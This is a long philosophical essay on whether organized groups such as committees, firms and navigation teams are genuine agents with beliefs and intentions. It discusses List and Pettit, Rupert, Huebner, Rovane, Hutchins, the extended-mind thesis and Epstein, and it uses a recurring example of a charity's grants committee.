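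The theorem supports the step from premise 3 to premise 4 only for groups that share power, have to reach a view on most questions, and can't rely on their members to think alike. Other groups can be consistent without holding views that their members lack. A group under a dictator is consistent, but its judgments are always the dictator's, and Pettit says that it might just be one person with a lot of assistants. A group that acts only when it is unanimous never departs from its members' views either. List and Pettit answer that such a group would hardly ever get anything done. That is often true, but the grants committee could adopt unanimity and fund fewer halls.

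Such a group can decide to do something that every member opposes. Pettit imagines three worker-owners deciding whether to give up a pay raise to buy a device that protects them from electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the device works, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each condition has a two-to-one majority. If they use the premise-based procedure, which means voting on each condition separately, the group decides to give up the raise. Pettit says that when the chair announces this, the group intends something that none of its members intends. The members form their individual intentions to go along with it afterwards, as a result of the group's decision.

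According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on shared agency, the table in Pettit's example leaves out part of what the workers think. I think this is the example's weakest point.

The workers also intend to keep the group's decisions consistent, which is why they follow the premise-based procedure. Once we include these intentions, the members' attitudes seem to explain the group's decision without a group mind. The entry adds that this criticism relies on strong assumptions about how to explain a group's rationality. Still, the criticism limits what the example proves. We can't work out the group's judgment about the raise from the workers' views on the raise alone, but we may be able to work it out from everything they think, plus the procedure and its history. This leaves open whether the group is real or only a way of speaking.

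Members can also exploit the procedure. Omar wants the committee to refuse the roof. If it votes only on the conditions, he can pretend to think the hall would survive. The committee then decides by two votes to one that the hall would survive, and refuses the roof. Only Ruth believes the committee's official view about the hall, which it adopted because Omar wanted the roof refused. The committee is still consistent, but an observer who ignored Omar's motives would misunderstand why it believes what it does.

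The final premise is Pettit's view that an agent must form, revise and act on its attitudes in a broadly rational way. He thinks shared intentions of the kind Bratman describes don't guarantee this. People could share an intention to adopt whatever the majority currently favors as the group's view, and the group would then contradict itself from one month to the next. A group that corrects its contradictions behaves like an agent, and Pettit sees no good reason to think it only appears to be one.

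Pettit argues that the committee can't exist without Ines, Omar and Ruth but is still a separate center of attitudes, because its attitudes can differ from theirs. This is his reply to the objection that counting the committee as well as its members counts the same people twice. The committee is a limited center of attitudes, with no perception of its own and opinions only on matters related to its purpose. Pettit calls such groups persons "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

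Townsend's puzzle about how a group becomes an agent applies to straw votes too, since it takes a whole agent to check its own beliefs for contradictions. Townsend also doubts that people can jointly intend to become parts of a larger agent's machinery, and suggests that recognition by outsiders may help to create the group agent. Outsiders probably help, since the committee has a reason to check its minutes when people at the hall complain about inconsistent decisions. But Ines, Omar and Ruth can each intend that they all read the old minutes before voting, and they remain agents when they accept a result they voted against.

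Choosing a procedure raises a similar worry, because the choice seems to need a procedure of its own. Pettit answers that members can't vote on everything, and that they accept some procedures just by following them when they could object or leave.

### Decision structures and voices

The idea that an organization's procedures make it an agent is older than the theorem. In 1979, the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure that turns what its employees do and intend into what the corporation does and intends. This structure consists of an organization chart and rules for recognizing which decisions are the corporation's own. In the grants committee, the chart would include the three seats and the treasurer, and the recognition rule might be that a decision counts as the committee's if a majority votes for it at a meeting.

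Pettit regards French's structure as broadly the same as the organizational structure in his own work with List. The theorem adds a constraint on that structure. A rule that recognizes every majority vote as the committee's view will produce contradictory views if the members' opinions fall into certain patterns. The structure must therefore identify which decisions belong to the group and also keep them consistent enough to act on.

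Pettit's 2023 account has five elements. A group agent pursues its purposes flexibly, and its members intentionally go along with their roles. The members also authorize and construct a voice that speaks for the group, and the group can then make commitments.

The idea of a voice comes from Thomas Hobbes. In the simplest case, the members authorize one spokesperson to state what the group wants and believes, and to tell them how to act on it. If the members accept this authority, the spokesperson's statement that the group intends something makes it true, rather than reporting an intention the group already had. Hobbes thought a majority vote could also serve as the group's voice, but the discursive dilemma shows that majority voting can produce contradictory judgments. So Pettit thinks the members have to construct a voice, for example by taking straw votes and resolving the conflicts. There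 are usually several ways to resolve a conflict, so the members' opinions on the separate questions don't determine the result, and the group has to decide.

An entry in the minutes only reports a group's decision, so it isn't quite a voice in this sense. If the secretary writes "refused" after a vote to pay, the members can correct the mistake at the next meeting. Ten years later, when nobody remembers the vote, no one can correct it, and the entry has much the same effect as a decision for the members who rely on it.

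The last element is commitment. Someone who merely reports an intention and then fails to act has two excuses: she was wrong about her own mind, or she changed it. A group can't use the first excuse, because its authorized voice created the intention. It can also give up the second by pledging to act. Pettit thinks groups can pledge intentions but not beliefs, which have to stay open to new evidence. A group may keep a pledge because it wants others to trust its word in the future. If Ines, Omar and Ruth promise a hall £4,000 for next spring and then all resign, their successors have the same reason to pay, provided they find out about the promise.

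## Whether group agents are real or a way of speaking

The treasurer of the hall that was promised £4,000 has never met the grants committee's new members, but she still expects the money. She reasons that the committee will pay because it wants to keep halls open, wants people to trust its word, and can read the promise in its minutes.

The treasurer is taking what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by assuming that it is rational. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will act accordingly. For example, someone who sees a pawn attacking a chess program's queen can predict that the program will move the queen, without knowing its code. Dennett holds that a system really does have beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts a wide range of its behavior.

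Deborah Tollefsen argued in 2002 that this applies to organizations. In a review of Bryce Huebner's *Macrocognition*, she explains that we can usefully predict a great many actions of some corporations this way, which gives us reason to think they are intentional agents.

The method needs a restriction, because it gives some correct predictions about anything. If we say that a lectern believes it is in the best spot in the room and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it won't move, but we knew that already. Attributing beliefs has to let us predict something that we couldn't predict from a simpler description. For a group, the simpler description is usually a description of one member. If Ines makes all of a committee's decisions, for example, we can predict what the committee will do by predicting what she will do.

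When the members share power, their opinions about paying for a roof may not predict the committee's decision. A forecaster who also studied the procedure, the old minutes and each member's view of every condition might do better than the hall's treasurer. But he would need to know far more and start again whenever a member was replaced, while the treasurer's description works for the committee in both year four and year fifteen.

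Moen denies that treating groups as agents helps us predict and explain their behavior, and thinks that List and Pettit underestimate how strategically members act. If Omar misreports his views to block a grant, the treasurer's prediction may fail. So the case for treating a group as an agent depends partly on how often its members misreport their views.

### Three kinds of fiction

Pettit distinguishes three things that people might mean by calling group agents fictions: that they are expressive, pragmatic or theoretical fictions.

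If group agents are expressive fictions, talk of what a group wants is metaphorical, like saying that the market is nervous. Such sentences can still convey something true. Rupert points out in *Against Group Cognitive States* that the average American family had about 3.14 members in 2000, although no actual family did. "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" might similarly be true because of facts about Microsoft's employees, even if Microsoft itself has no intention. Pettit answers that organized groups really do function as agents. Unlike the average family, a committee can make a promise and be held to it.

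On the pragmatic version, the agency is real but belongs to someone other than the group. When a king speaks for a country, for example, it is convenient to treat his will as the country's. Pettit replies that when a group's members share power, there may be no one whose will can be treated as the group's. In his example, none of the three worker-owners favored giving up the raise, yet the group decided to give it up, so the decision can't simply be that of one worker or of a majority.

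Those who call group agents theoretical fictions think that a good theory of society could do without them. Pettit answers that a theory limited to individuals would miss important patterns, since we can't generally work out a group's attitude to a question from its members' attitudes to it. This is the weakest of the three replies, because a theory of individuals can also include their other attitudes and their procedures, as with the worker-owners.

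### The argument from parsimony

Rupert thinks that such a theory would leave nothing for group minds to explain. The argument concerns cognitive states, the states that help to produce intelligent behavior, and sets consciousness aside. In outline:

1. If we can't show that a group's cognitive states would explain anything distinctive, and we have no independent reason to believe in them, we should tentatively conclude that they don't exist.
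2. In familiar cases, the cognitive states of individuals, together with the physical things that they use and pass to each other, already explain what happens.
3. A further cognitive state of the group would therefore be idle.
4. We have no independent reason to believe in such states.
5. So we should tentatively conclude that groups have no cognitive states.

Suppose Microsoft hires Sally. She receives an offer letter, an office key and regular payments because people on a hiring committee voted for her, someone sent the letter, and someone else arranged the payments. Rupert sees no need to also attribute an intention to Microsoft. The same kind of explanation covers the grants committee's rejection of the hall with the missing accounts, and in it the archive is only a physical thing that people use.

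Robert Goldstone and Todd Gureckis have objected that the same reasoning would eliminate individual minds. Neurons presumably provide a complete causal explanation of Sally's behavior, so her beliefs wouldn't be needed to explain it either. Rupert gives two answers.

One is that we have independent evidence of individual minds. We are often wrong about our motives, but hardly about whether we have any cognitive states at all. Even if we know our own minds only through a theory, its success in predicting what people do is evidence for the states it describes. This last point may help Rupert's opponents, since the hall's treasurer can also cite successful predictions about the committee.

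Rupert puts more weight on the difference between explanations of the same kind and explanations of different kinds. Individual beliefs and group beliefs both belong to psychology, so a good psychological theory shouldn't posit group beliefs if individual beliefs are enough. Neurons, however, belong to a different science. Many different arrangements of neurons could produce the same belief, and a simple psychological pattern might correspond to a disorderly mix of neural facts. This gives us a reason to keep individual psychology, but the reason doesn't apply to group psychology.

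List and Pettit accept that we use the same vocabulary for groups and their members, while we don't describe neurons as having beliefs. They think the comparison between groups and brains still holds, because in both cases it is hard to predict the whole from its parts. Over fifteen years, quite different people with different motives have kept the committee to the same goal, which looks like the kind of pattern that can justify a higher-level description. But there is also a simple pattern in their individual psychology, since all of them could read the rule on page one and chose to follow it.

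Some group patterns are surprising even though they have a simple explanation in terms of individuals. If 80% of the food is at one site and 20% at another, many kinds of animals divide themselves between the sites in roughly those proportions, as if the group had solved a problem. A single great tit also visits sites in proportion to the food it has found there, so releasing a hundred of them is enough to produce the pattern. The committee's judgments don't follow from its members' opinions by simple addition like this, but individuals and their rules may still explain them.

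A defender might instead say that groups have cognitive states whether or not those states have effects beyond those of the members' own states. A rock has a mass even if the masses of its particles account for all of the mass's effects, because our theory of mass implies that it does. Rupert replies that our theories of individual cognition don't imply that ordinary groups have cognitive states. Groups lack the sort of mental representations that cognitive science posits in people, and they also act differently. A person might warn the police by flipping a light switch, and flip the switch by reaching for it, which consists of carrying out a motor routine. A group's action usually consists, ultimately, of another agent's action. Rupert allows for exceptions, such as a company with an automated factory.

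In a related argument against List and Pettit, Spiegel says that treating a group as one agent may give a shorter description, but that this is only a practical advantage. Spiegel's example is thermodynamics, which is simpler than statistical mechanics but still reduces to it. The example could undermine the argument, since a gas has a temperature even though we can explain that temperature by the motion of particles.

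Spiegel also denies that the discursive dilemma shows that groups have minds. If the members' votes don't combine into a consistent view, we can say that the members have failed to form one, or adjust the rules until they reach a result that most of them accept. This argument weakens any claim that the theorem alone proves that group agents exist. It does less to weaken Pettit's claim that a group is an agent if it has repaired its procedures and keeps acting on the results.

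Spiegel's alternative comes from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. On this account, early humans became able to share goals because they had to hunt together or starve. About 150,000 years ago, larger groups developed norms that let people coordinate with strangers. All of these changes take place in individuals, so the account could explain how people became capable of running a committee whether or not the committee is itself an agent.

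Spiegel's last criticism concerns responsibility. US regulators fined Facebook around five billion dollars for privacy violations, but the cost may have fallen on employees and investors who knew nothing about the violations. Spiegel concludes that we can't infer that a group is a real agent from our practice of blaming groups. That seems right, although an unfair penalty doesn't show that there was no agent to blame.

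### Problems that groups solve

Without first settling what cognition is, Georg Theiner, Colin Allen and Goldstone tried in 2010 to show that group cognition exists. They looked at particular abilities that groups seem to have, such as problem solving and memory. Ludwig argues in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* (2015) that their examples establish much less than group cognition.

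In one example, people crossing a lawn tend to follow the tracks of earlier walkers, and the resulting paths can come close to the shortest network connecting the buildings. Finding that network is a hard mathematical problem, but Ludwig denies that the walkers solve it, because solving a problem requires trying to solve it and none of them is thinking about it. Besides, whatever paths emerged, we could invent a problem to which they were the answer. If university planners had arranged the conditions to produce short paths, the planners would have solved the network problem.

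Another experiment did give people a common task. Each participant controlled one point in a network and had to choose its color so that no two neighboring points matched. Groups usually succeeded, sometimes faster when people could see only their neighbors' choices. Theiner and colleagues noted that an individual would need sophisticated reasoning to solve such problems. Ludwig thinks we can't infer from this that the group reasons. If one person lifts a piano, that person is the only agent of the lifting, but it doesn't follow that when six people lift it, there is a seventh agent.

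Theiner and colleagues also rely on the parity principle that a group is engaged in cognition when it does something we would call cognitive if it happened in a head. According to Ludwig, this principle is false if it compares only inputs and outputs, because two systems can give the same answers when only one of them is thinking. If it compares the processes in detail, it doesn't help show that groups think, because we would have to imagine many people choosing colors inside someone's head, and it is not obvious that the person whose head it is would have solved anything.

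Ludwig concludes only that these arguments fail. He allows that a system made of thinkers could itself be a thinker and does not reject functionalism. The examples lack evidence that a group has the right internal organization.

### Groups organized like minds

Huebner's theory in *Macrocognition* (2014) describes what that organization might be. As Tollefsen reports, Huebner thinks of an individual mind as a large collection of simple specialized systems, each of which does a limited job and passes on its results. A group could be built in much the same way. But Huebner rules out attributing a mind to a group in three kinds of cases:

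- A few powerful people set the group up to achieve their own goals.
- The group's behavior results from simple rules that each individual follows, as when termites build a nest.
- The members already have the same kind of ability as the group, and the group's computations are no more sophisticated than theirs.

The third restriction excludes the stock market. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, traders sold shares in four companies that had helped build and launch it. Three of the stocks stabilized during the day, but Morton Thiokol's kept falling. James Surowiecki suggested that the market had judged Thiokol responsible. On Huebner's view, the traders made the judgments and the market only combined them.

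Huebner then requires a group mind to behave flexibly in ways that the intentional stance predicts, and to have a suitable structure:

1. It contains subsystems that each work on a particular computational task.
2. Individuals or smaller groups, with their equipment, carry out these tasks, and local connections combine their results into larger representations.
3. Each connection uses a "trading language", which lets one subsystem use another's results without following how it reached them.

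A crime scene investigation team might qualify. A fingerprint examiner can report a match to a detective who couldn't have found it, and the detective can fit it into an account of the crime. Large physics collaborations are another candidate. The grants committee is a poor candidate because its three members do much the same work, and its judgments about halls are of the same kind as theirs.

Huebner thus accepts much of Rupert's criticism, including that group beliefs built directly out of members' beliefs, as in Gilbert's theory or List and Pettit's, would be superfluous. On his account, minds come in degrees. Few real groups have robust ones, though a honeybee colony has a minimal one. Tollefsen is more optimistic, and thinks the intentional stance is more discriminating than Huebner allows. Someone investigating a company's legal guilt tries to fit years of its behavior into an intelligible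 story, rather than just guess its next move, and this is likely to fail if the company has no unified perspective.

### Agents of different sizes

Most participants in this debate assume that individual human beings are agents and ask whether groups can be agents too. Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, starts instead from the idea that an agent is a set of thoughts and actions held together by a commitment to rational unity. An agent with this commitment tries to resolve conflicts among its beliefs, accept what follows from them, rank its options coherently, and do what is best in light of everything it thinks. The commitment is more than a tendency to behave consistently, because an agent can have it and still fail, provided it regards the failure as a reason to criticize itself.

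Biology doesn't determine which thoughts must be unified to form an agent. People unify their thoughts because some project requires it, and this can produce an agent whether the project covers part of a life, a whole life, or parts of many lives. A human being who is simply moved by the desires of the moment isn't yet an agent.

Rovane's example is a philosophy department designing a PhD curriculum. If its members just argue and vote, they may only be able to tell a student who asks why a course is required that the vote went that way. They could instead pool all their relevant thoughts and work out what these jointly support. The department would then have reasons of its own, even if no single professor went through all the reasoning.

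On this view, a professor's thoughts about the curriculum belong to the department's point of view, while thoughts about the professor's marriage or own research belong to another. Most human members of a group agent therefore contribute some thoughts to the group, and their remaining projects belong to a separate agent within the same human that is somewhat smaller than "human size". Rovane calls this rational fragmentation and denies that it is a defect, because each agent can be perfectly rational within its own boundaries.

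On this view, Ruth's reasoning about the halls in general may belong to the grants committee, while her concern for her own valley belongs to the smaller agent. But if all three members bargain for their private aims, the committee may have no point of view, however consistent its decisions. Pettit's procedures would still give it an orderly record, but would not make it an agent in Rovane's sense.

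List and Pettit find the idea of several autonomous voices within one person "little short of comic". The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects that a human being has only one body to act with and so must be unified, at least at any given time. Rovane replies that coordinated movement is not the same as rational unity, since animals without our rational capacities also coordinate their movements.

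A difficulty remains when Ruth has to decide whether to spend an evening on the committee's papers or with her family, because the decision seems to require one point of view that takes in both. Rovane can say that the smaller agent knows about the committee's project and has reasons to help with it, as a parent can help a child learn ballet without having a reason to learn ballet herself. But when Ruth reads the papers, it is hard to see what makes her thoughts the committee's rather than those of a helpful member.

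Rovane allows one fairly clear exception to fragmentation. In Rousseau's ideal state, the community exists only to protect its citizens' lives and liberty, and each citizen supports it as a means to her own ends. If such a state is possible and really is an agent, its members can remain whole agents too.

### Where the group ends

Whatever unifies a group agent must also distinguish it from its surroundings. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde include this individuality requirement in their definition of agency. When an observer calls a desk, a lamp and a chair a "workspace", the boundary depends on the observer's interests.

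Enactivists try to explain how an agent can draw its own boundary instead. Suppose process A sustains B, B sustains C, and C sustains A. The three form a closed loop, which is precarious if each would run down without the others. A plant's roots, stem and leaves roughly form such a loop. The sun is outside it, because the plant depends on the sun but does nothing to sustain it.

Two friends who paint a house together don't form such a loop, since either can carry on alone. A painting firm may form one if one partner finds the customers and the other does the painting. The painter soon runs out of work if the other partner stops finding customers, and that partner can't stay in business without the income from painting.

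It is unclear whether the grants committee counts as self-sustaining, because its meetings depend on money that other people in the charity raise. Donors may give because the committee spends the money well, but that feedback also depends on the fundraisers and the treasurer, so the self-sustaining individual would be the charity rather than the committee. For Rovane, by contrast, three people with a common project and a commitment to reason about it as one could be an agent even if someone else paid for everything.

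### Facts and words

Some of these disagreements are factual and would remain if everyone stopped using the word "agent". One is whether a description of the committee's goals predicts its decisions better than a description of its members does, and formal and statistical tests are relevant to it. Others are whether any physics collaboration has the structure that Huebner describes, and how often people like Omar misreport their views.

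Other disagreements are largely verbal. An enactivist requires an agent to sustain itself, while List does not. They could agree on everything a committee does and on who pays for it, and still disagree about whether to call it an agent.

"Belief" is a harder case. List argues that our best social science attributes beliefs and desires to firms, and that we should provisionally take this at face value. In *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, Rupert (2019) questions whether a firm's beliefs are the same kind of state as a person's. People once used "jade" for what turned out to be two different minerals, and "belief" might likewise cover two different things. In a person, a belief interacts with perception, fear, memory, hope and much else, and most of this is missing in a firm. If we define belief so loosely that firms clearly have it, the definition may not pick out anything that explains human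 behavior. Research could show whether one useful scientific category includes both, so the dispute is partly factual.

Rupert and Pettit might also agree on every prediction about the committee but disagree about whether its belief is something more than its members' states, procedures and papers. This dispute is about what exists, and further observation of the committee might not settle it. Rovane's disagreement with List and Pettit is instead about which thoughts a person ought to bring together when she decides what to do. Watching how Ruth votes wouldn't tell us whether she ought to set her valley aside.

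## Whether records and tools are parts of the agent

The grants committee rejected the hall that never sent its accounts because a member searched the archive. The archive clearly mattered, but it is easy to run together three claims about how:

- *Causation*: records cause some of what the group does.
- *Dependence*: some facts about the group hold partly because of facts about its records, and not just as an effect of them.
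- *Parthood*: records are among the things that make up the group agent.

Something can help cause a group's decision without the decision depending on it. Suppose Omar reads a newspaper article about dishonest builders and votes against a grant because of it. The article helps cause the committee's refusal, but the votes and the majority rule make it a refusal. If Omar had voted the same way out of bad temper, the committee would still have refused.

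Dependence doesn't establish parthood either. Epstein (2022), in *Why group mental states are not exhaustively determined by member states*, gives the example of Matisse's painting *Le Bonheur de Vivre*, which exists only because Matisse painted it, although Matisse was never part of it. Similarly, suppose the charity's rules say that a grant is approved only once the chair has signed the entry in the minute book. Whether the committee has approved a grant then depends on the signature in the book, but it doesn't follow that the book is part of the committee.

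### Finding a ship's position

The best-known study of thinking that involves both a team and its tools took place on the navigation bridge of a U.S. Navy ship. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) gives the ship the pseudonym USS *Palau*. He set out to study how individuals think at work, and realized only after his first period at sea how much it mattered that the thinking was spread across the team.

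On the open sea, one person can usually do the navigation. Near land there may be too much work for anyone to do alone, so a team takes over and repeats a procedure called the fix cycle:

1. Observers on the two sides of the bridge aim telescopic sights at landmarks and read off each landmark's bearing, a three-digit number of degrees.
2. They report the numbers by phone to a recorder, who writes them in the bearing log.
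3. For each bearing, the plotter uses a one-armed protractor to draw a line through the landmark on the chart. If the bearing is right, the ship is somewhere on that line.
4. The plotter marks the ship's position where three such lines meet.

Two lines that aren't parallel always cross, even if one of the bearings is wrong, so the third line serves as a check. In practice the three lines form a small triangle, and a mistake usually makes it larger. For example, if a landmark is two nautical miles away and an observer's reading is off by ten degrees, the line misses the ship's true position by about 640 meters. The plotter can see from the large triangle that there is a mistake, but not which bearing is wrong.

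In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed teams on several ships. The teams made surprisingly many errors but corrected nearly all of them before the errors left the team. One reason is the triangle. Another is that people start with the simple job of taking bearings and later move on to plotting, so the person who receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it.

The log lists the bearings used for each fix, and the chart shows the ship's position plotted from them. According to *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a summary of the case, the chart gives the team a permanent record of positions, whereas each new reading on a gauge or sight replaces the last.

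An observer can do the job by treating a bearing as a string of digits, without thinking about direction. The plotter works out what the digits mean but doesn't need to look at the landmark. So if we study any one person, we miss most of the steps from the landmark to the position. Hutchins therefore treats the team and its instruments as the unit that computes. He describes computation as the movement of representations through a series of media, which covers steps in people's heads as well as in the log and on the chart. The tools also change what each person has to do. Someone with a protractor and a chart can find the position by drawing lines, and the people who made the chart did much of the work in advance.

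This is good evidence that the instruments are parts of a process that finds the ship's position, but weaker evidence that they are parts of an agent. Hutchins is choosing a unit of analysis, and the navigation team exists to inform the conning officer, who is responsible for the ship's movements. A system that has goals and acts on them would probably have to include the officer, and perhaps the whole ship.

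We could also credit the plotter with the fix. Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, points out that other people's work can become part of one individual's thinking, which is different from group thinking. Writing about research teams, Pritchard asks anyone who attributes a result to the group to explain why a more modest description isn't enough. On the *Palau*, the best answer may be that the team's way of catching errors depends on how the jobs overlap, not just on the plotter's skill.

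### Otto's notebook and the minute book

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can extend into the objects around them. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide her. The notebook entry plays the same role for Otto, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also believed it before he looked up the address.

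They rely on the original parity principle, which Theiner and colleagues adapted for groups. Under this principle, if something in the world does what we would readily call part of a cognitive process if it happened in a head, then it is part of a cognitive process.

This doesn't turn every book that Otto might open into part of his mind. Clark and Chalmers point to four features of the notebook: Otto uses it constantly, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he consciously endorsed the information at some earlier time. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever having consciously accepted them. The committee's two kinds of record do quite differently on these conditions:

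| Condition | Minute book | Large archive that few people read |
|---|---|---|
| Constantly used | Yes for page one and the recent minutes, but not for the old volumes | No, unless members search it as a matter of routine |
| Easily accessed | Yes, if it is on the table at meetings | Yes with the search tool, hardly at all without it |
| Automatically trusted | Mostly, since members act on old decisions without voting again | No, since members weigh a referee's letter like any other evidence |
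| Earlier endorsed | Yes, if the committee approves its minutes | Mostly not, since applicants and referees wrote much of it |

The condition about use applies to the whole resource rather than to each entry. Otto may look up the museum only once, but he consults the notebook all day. The archive could meet this condition even if nobody had opened the file on a particular hall for eleven years, as long as members searched for every applicant's name before voting. That habit would make the archive more like Otto's notebook than any improvement to the files would.

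The endorsement condition is harder to apply. None of the members in year fifteen approved the minutes of year four. If anyone who endorsed those minutes is still there, it is the committee itself. So the minute book meets the condition only if the committee is a single subject that has lasted through a complete change of members. Clark and Chalmers could start with Otto, whom everyone already counts as a believer. Their argument might show that a group's mind extends into its papers, but it can't show that the group has a mind.

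Pritchard takes extended cognition for granted but still has doubts about Otto. Looking something up in a notebook is never quite as fluent as remembering it. If we decided that fluency doesn't matter, far too many uses of technology might count as extended thinking, a worry philosophers call cognitive bloat. The archive is slower to consult than Otto's notebook, and if we relaxed the conditions enough to include it, we would probably have to include the county library too.

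Even if Otto's belief does involve the notebook, it isn't obvious what has been extended. Epstein separates three versions of the idea. For the committee, they would be:

- The committee's belief lies partly in the archive, although the archive isn't part of the committee.
- The archive has become part of the committee.
- The committee and the archive together form a larger system, and the belief belongs to that system.

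The archive is part of the committee in only one version. Epstein thinks this version is the most controversial and the one about a larger system is the least controversial.

### Being connected and being a part

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think that arguments like the one about Otto often mistake being closely connected, or coupled, to a process for being part of it. In their example, the metal strip in a thermostat expands and contracts with the temperature of the room, but the expansion takes place in the strip, not in the air. Otto's notebook may constantly affect his thinking, and his thinking may affect what he writes in it, but this alone doesn't show that any thinking takes place in the notebook.

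The objection is surely right that we can't infer parthood from causation, and it applies to the committee. The archive's influence on the vote does not make it part of the committee. A longer or tighter causal connection would not make it part of the committee either, because then the treasurer's telephone would also be a part.

Clark replies that the notebook doesn't have to think to be part of a system that thinks, any more than a single neuron does. On his view, the connection matters because it brings the notebook into a larger system, where it can play the role that memory plays for Inga. The four conditions are meant to describe that role, so they require much more than influence. This seems a fair answer to the charge of a simple fallacy, but it relies on functionalism. Someone who thinks a belief needs more than the right role can accept everything Clark says about the notebook and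 still deny that it is part of Otto's mind.

Adams and Aizawa hold that cognition requires states whose meaning doesn't come from conventions or from anyone's interpretation. The ink in Otto's notebook doesn't qualify, because it has meaning only through the way people use English. In a group, this requirement excludes votes and speech as well as written records. A raised hand means "yes" only by convention, and so does the word "yes" when Ruth says it to Omar. If conventional signs can't be part of a group's thinking, almost nothing that passes between its members can be, and the group will have hardly any thinking of its own. Rupert may accept that conclusion, since he already rejects group cognitive states. But someone who thinks the committee reasons by voting can't use this requirement to exclude the minute book, because it would exclude the votes too.

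Adams and Aizawa accept that cognition could have extended beyond the body, but hold that, as an empirical matter, it doesn't. They compare it with digestion in rabbits, which does. A rabbit partly digests its food and excretes it, bacteria from its intestines continue to break the food down, and the rabbit then eats it again. Theiner replies that biological systems of this kind are fairly common. A termite mound, for example, works as a breathing organ for the colony.

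Epstein finds it reasonable to say that a rabbit's digestive *process* takes place partly outside the rabbit. But few people would be tempted to say that the droppings on the grass are part of the rabbit's digestive *state*, let alone part of the rabbit. The same distinction is useful on the *Palau*, where the process of finding a position takes place partly in the log and on the chart. The committee's process of reaching a decision in year fifteen likewise took place partly in its archive. It doesn't follow in either case that the paper was part of the agent.

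### The night Starbucks became insolvent

Other arguments concern what groups depend on rather than minds. In *The Ant Trap* (2015), Epstein argues against the idea that the social world is made of people as an ant colony is made of ants. Many facts about the United States Supreme Court, for example, depend on much more than its nine justices, who don't determine the Court's powers, its membership, or even whether it exists.

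In his best-known example, Starbucks is short of money and underinsured. One night, while its owners, employees and accountants are all asleep, a power spike breaks the blenders and refrigerators in several shops, and the milk spoils. The company's assets no longer exceed its debts, so it has become insolvent. If what happens to a company supervened on facts about these people, Starbucks couldn't have become insolvent without some change in them.

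Guala (2022), in *Rescuing Ontological Individualism*, replies that Epstein counts too many things as social facts. Guala argues that individualists need only defend a claim about the properties that appear in scientific explanations, such as price, cost and profitability. Economists ignore the details of a firm's equipment, so for them the power spike merely triggers a process that they describe in other terms. They focus on the company's capacity to produce value, which standard economic theory explains by what individuals want. Guala doesn't claim to have proved individualism, only that examples like this can't refute it. To refute it, someone would have to show that social science explains more when it includes material properties.

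The reply's point about value seems weak. The customers wanted iced coffee as much as before, and the company lost value because it no longer had the ice. The restriction to scientific properties is stronger, but it changes the subject. The hall's treasurer wants to know what this committee will do about this promise, and she doesn't need a general law about committees. If the answer depends on whether a page survived a flood, that dependence is relevant to what the committee is like, even if no economist would put it in a model.

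Sugden (2015), in *Ontology, methodological individualism, and the foundations of the social sciences*, accepts more of Epstein's case. Making an espresso takes operations by both a barista and a machine, and Sugden sees no good reason to list only the barista's. But Sugden doubts that individualism about what exists has harmed economics, and *Brian Epstein's radical metaphysics*, a blog review of Epstein's book, raises similar doubts about social research in general.

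A more important limit here is that the Starbucks example concerns insolvency, which is a financial condition, not a belief or a goal. List and Pettit could agree that the power spike bankrupted the company and still say that its beliefs that night depended entirely on the people who were asleep.

### What fixes a group's attitudes

Epstein's 2022 paper addresses this question by challenging the thesis that the attitudes of a group's members completely determine the group's attitudes. He calls this thesis MEMBERS ONLY and finds it in nearly every theory of the subject, including those of Gilbert, Bratman, and List and Pettit. He considers six arguments against it and thinks that some of them fail.

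A successful argument against MEMBERS ONLY has to find a further fact that affects the group's attitudes after we have fixed both the members and their attitudes. Content externalism, the view that people's own attitudes depend on the outside world, does not by itself supply one. Someone who knows almost nothing about elms can still have beliefs about elms, because experts and the trees themselves help to fix what the word refers to. But if the outside world affects the group's attitudes only through the members' attitudes, MEMBERS ONLY is still true. The fact that outsiders decide who the members are is also compatible with the thesis. Once we know that Alice, Bob and Carol won the election, and what each of them thinks, we need nothing more, according to the thesis, to settle the group's attitudes.

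Epstein uses the Barnes Collection, which includes the Matisse, to explain how this could happen. The collection of about 4,000 objects depends on Albert Barnes, who collected them, but none of the individual works does. So a whole can depend on something outside it that none of its parts depends on, and a group's attitudes might too.

*The Ant Trap* argues that a group's attitudes depend partly on facts outside its members. Epstein reasons that group actions depend partly on such facts, and that a group's attitudes must fit its actions to play their role. Suppose that the charity's trustees change the committee's voting rule from a simple majority to unanimity. Ines and Omar then vote to pay for a roof and Ruth votes against. The grant would have passed under the old rule but now fails. It would be strange to say that the committee still intends to pay when nothing it does will lead to a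 payment. List and Pettit can answer that they always meant the members' attitudes *given the way the group is organized*. Epstein's argument then shows how much depends on that organization, including rules like the one the trustees changed.

Epstein doubts that extending a group's mind into its records helps refute MEMBERS ONLY. If the belief belongs to a larger system of people and papers, MEMBERS ONLY survives, because it is only about groups of people. To refute it, the group's own belief would have to lie partly outside the group. We would then need to make sense of where a group is and where its belief is, though the idea that a belief has a location is already dubious for one person. We would also have to show that a state can have parts outside the thing whose state it is. Epstein finds this combination of claims implausible.

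He is more hopeful about content externalism for the group itself. Suppose George remembers only "the categorical something-or-other", while Martha remembers "the something-or-other imperative". Together they have a thought about the categorical imperative, though neither has this thought alone. Neither could explain this idea of Kant's, and they rely on experts to determine what it is. So the pair's attitude depends on the experts in a way that neither member's attitude does, as a counterexample to MEMBERS ONLY requires.

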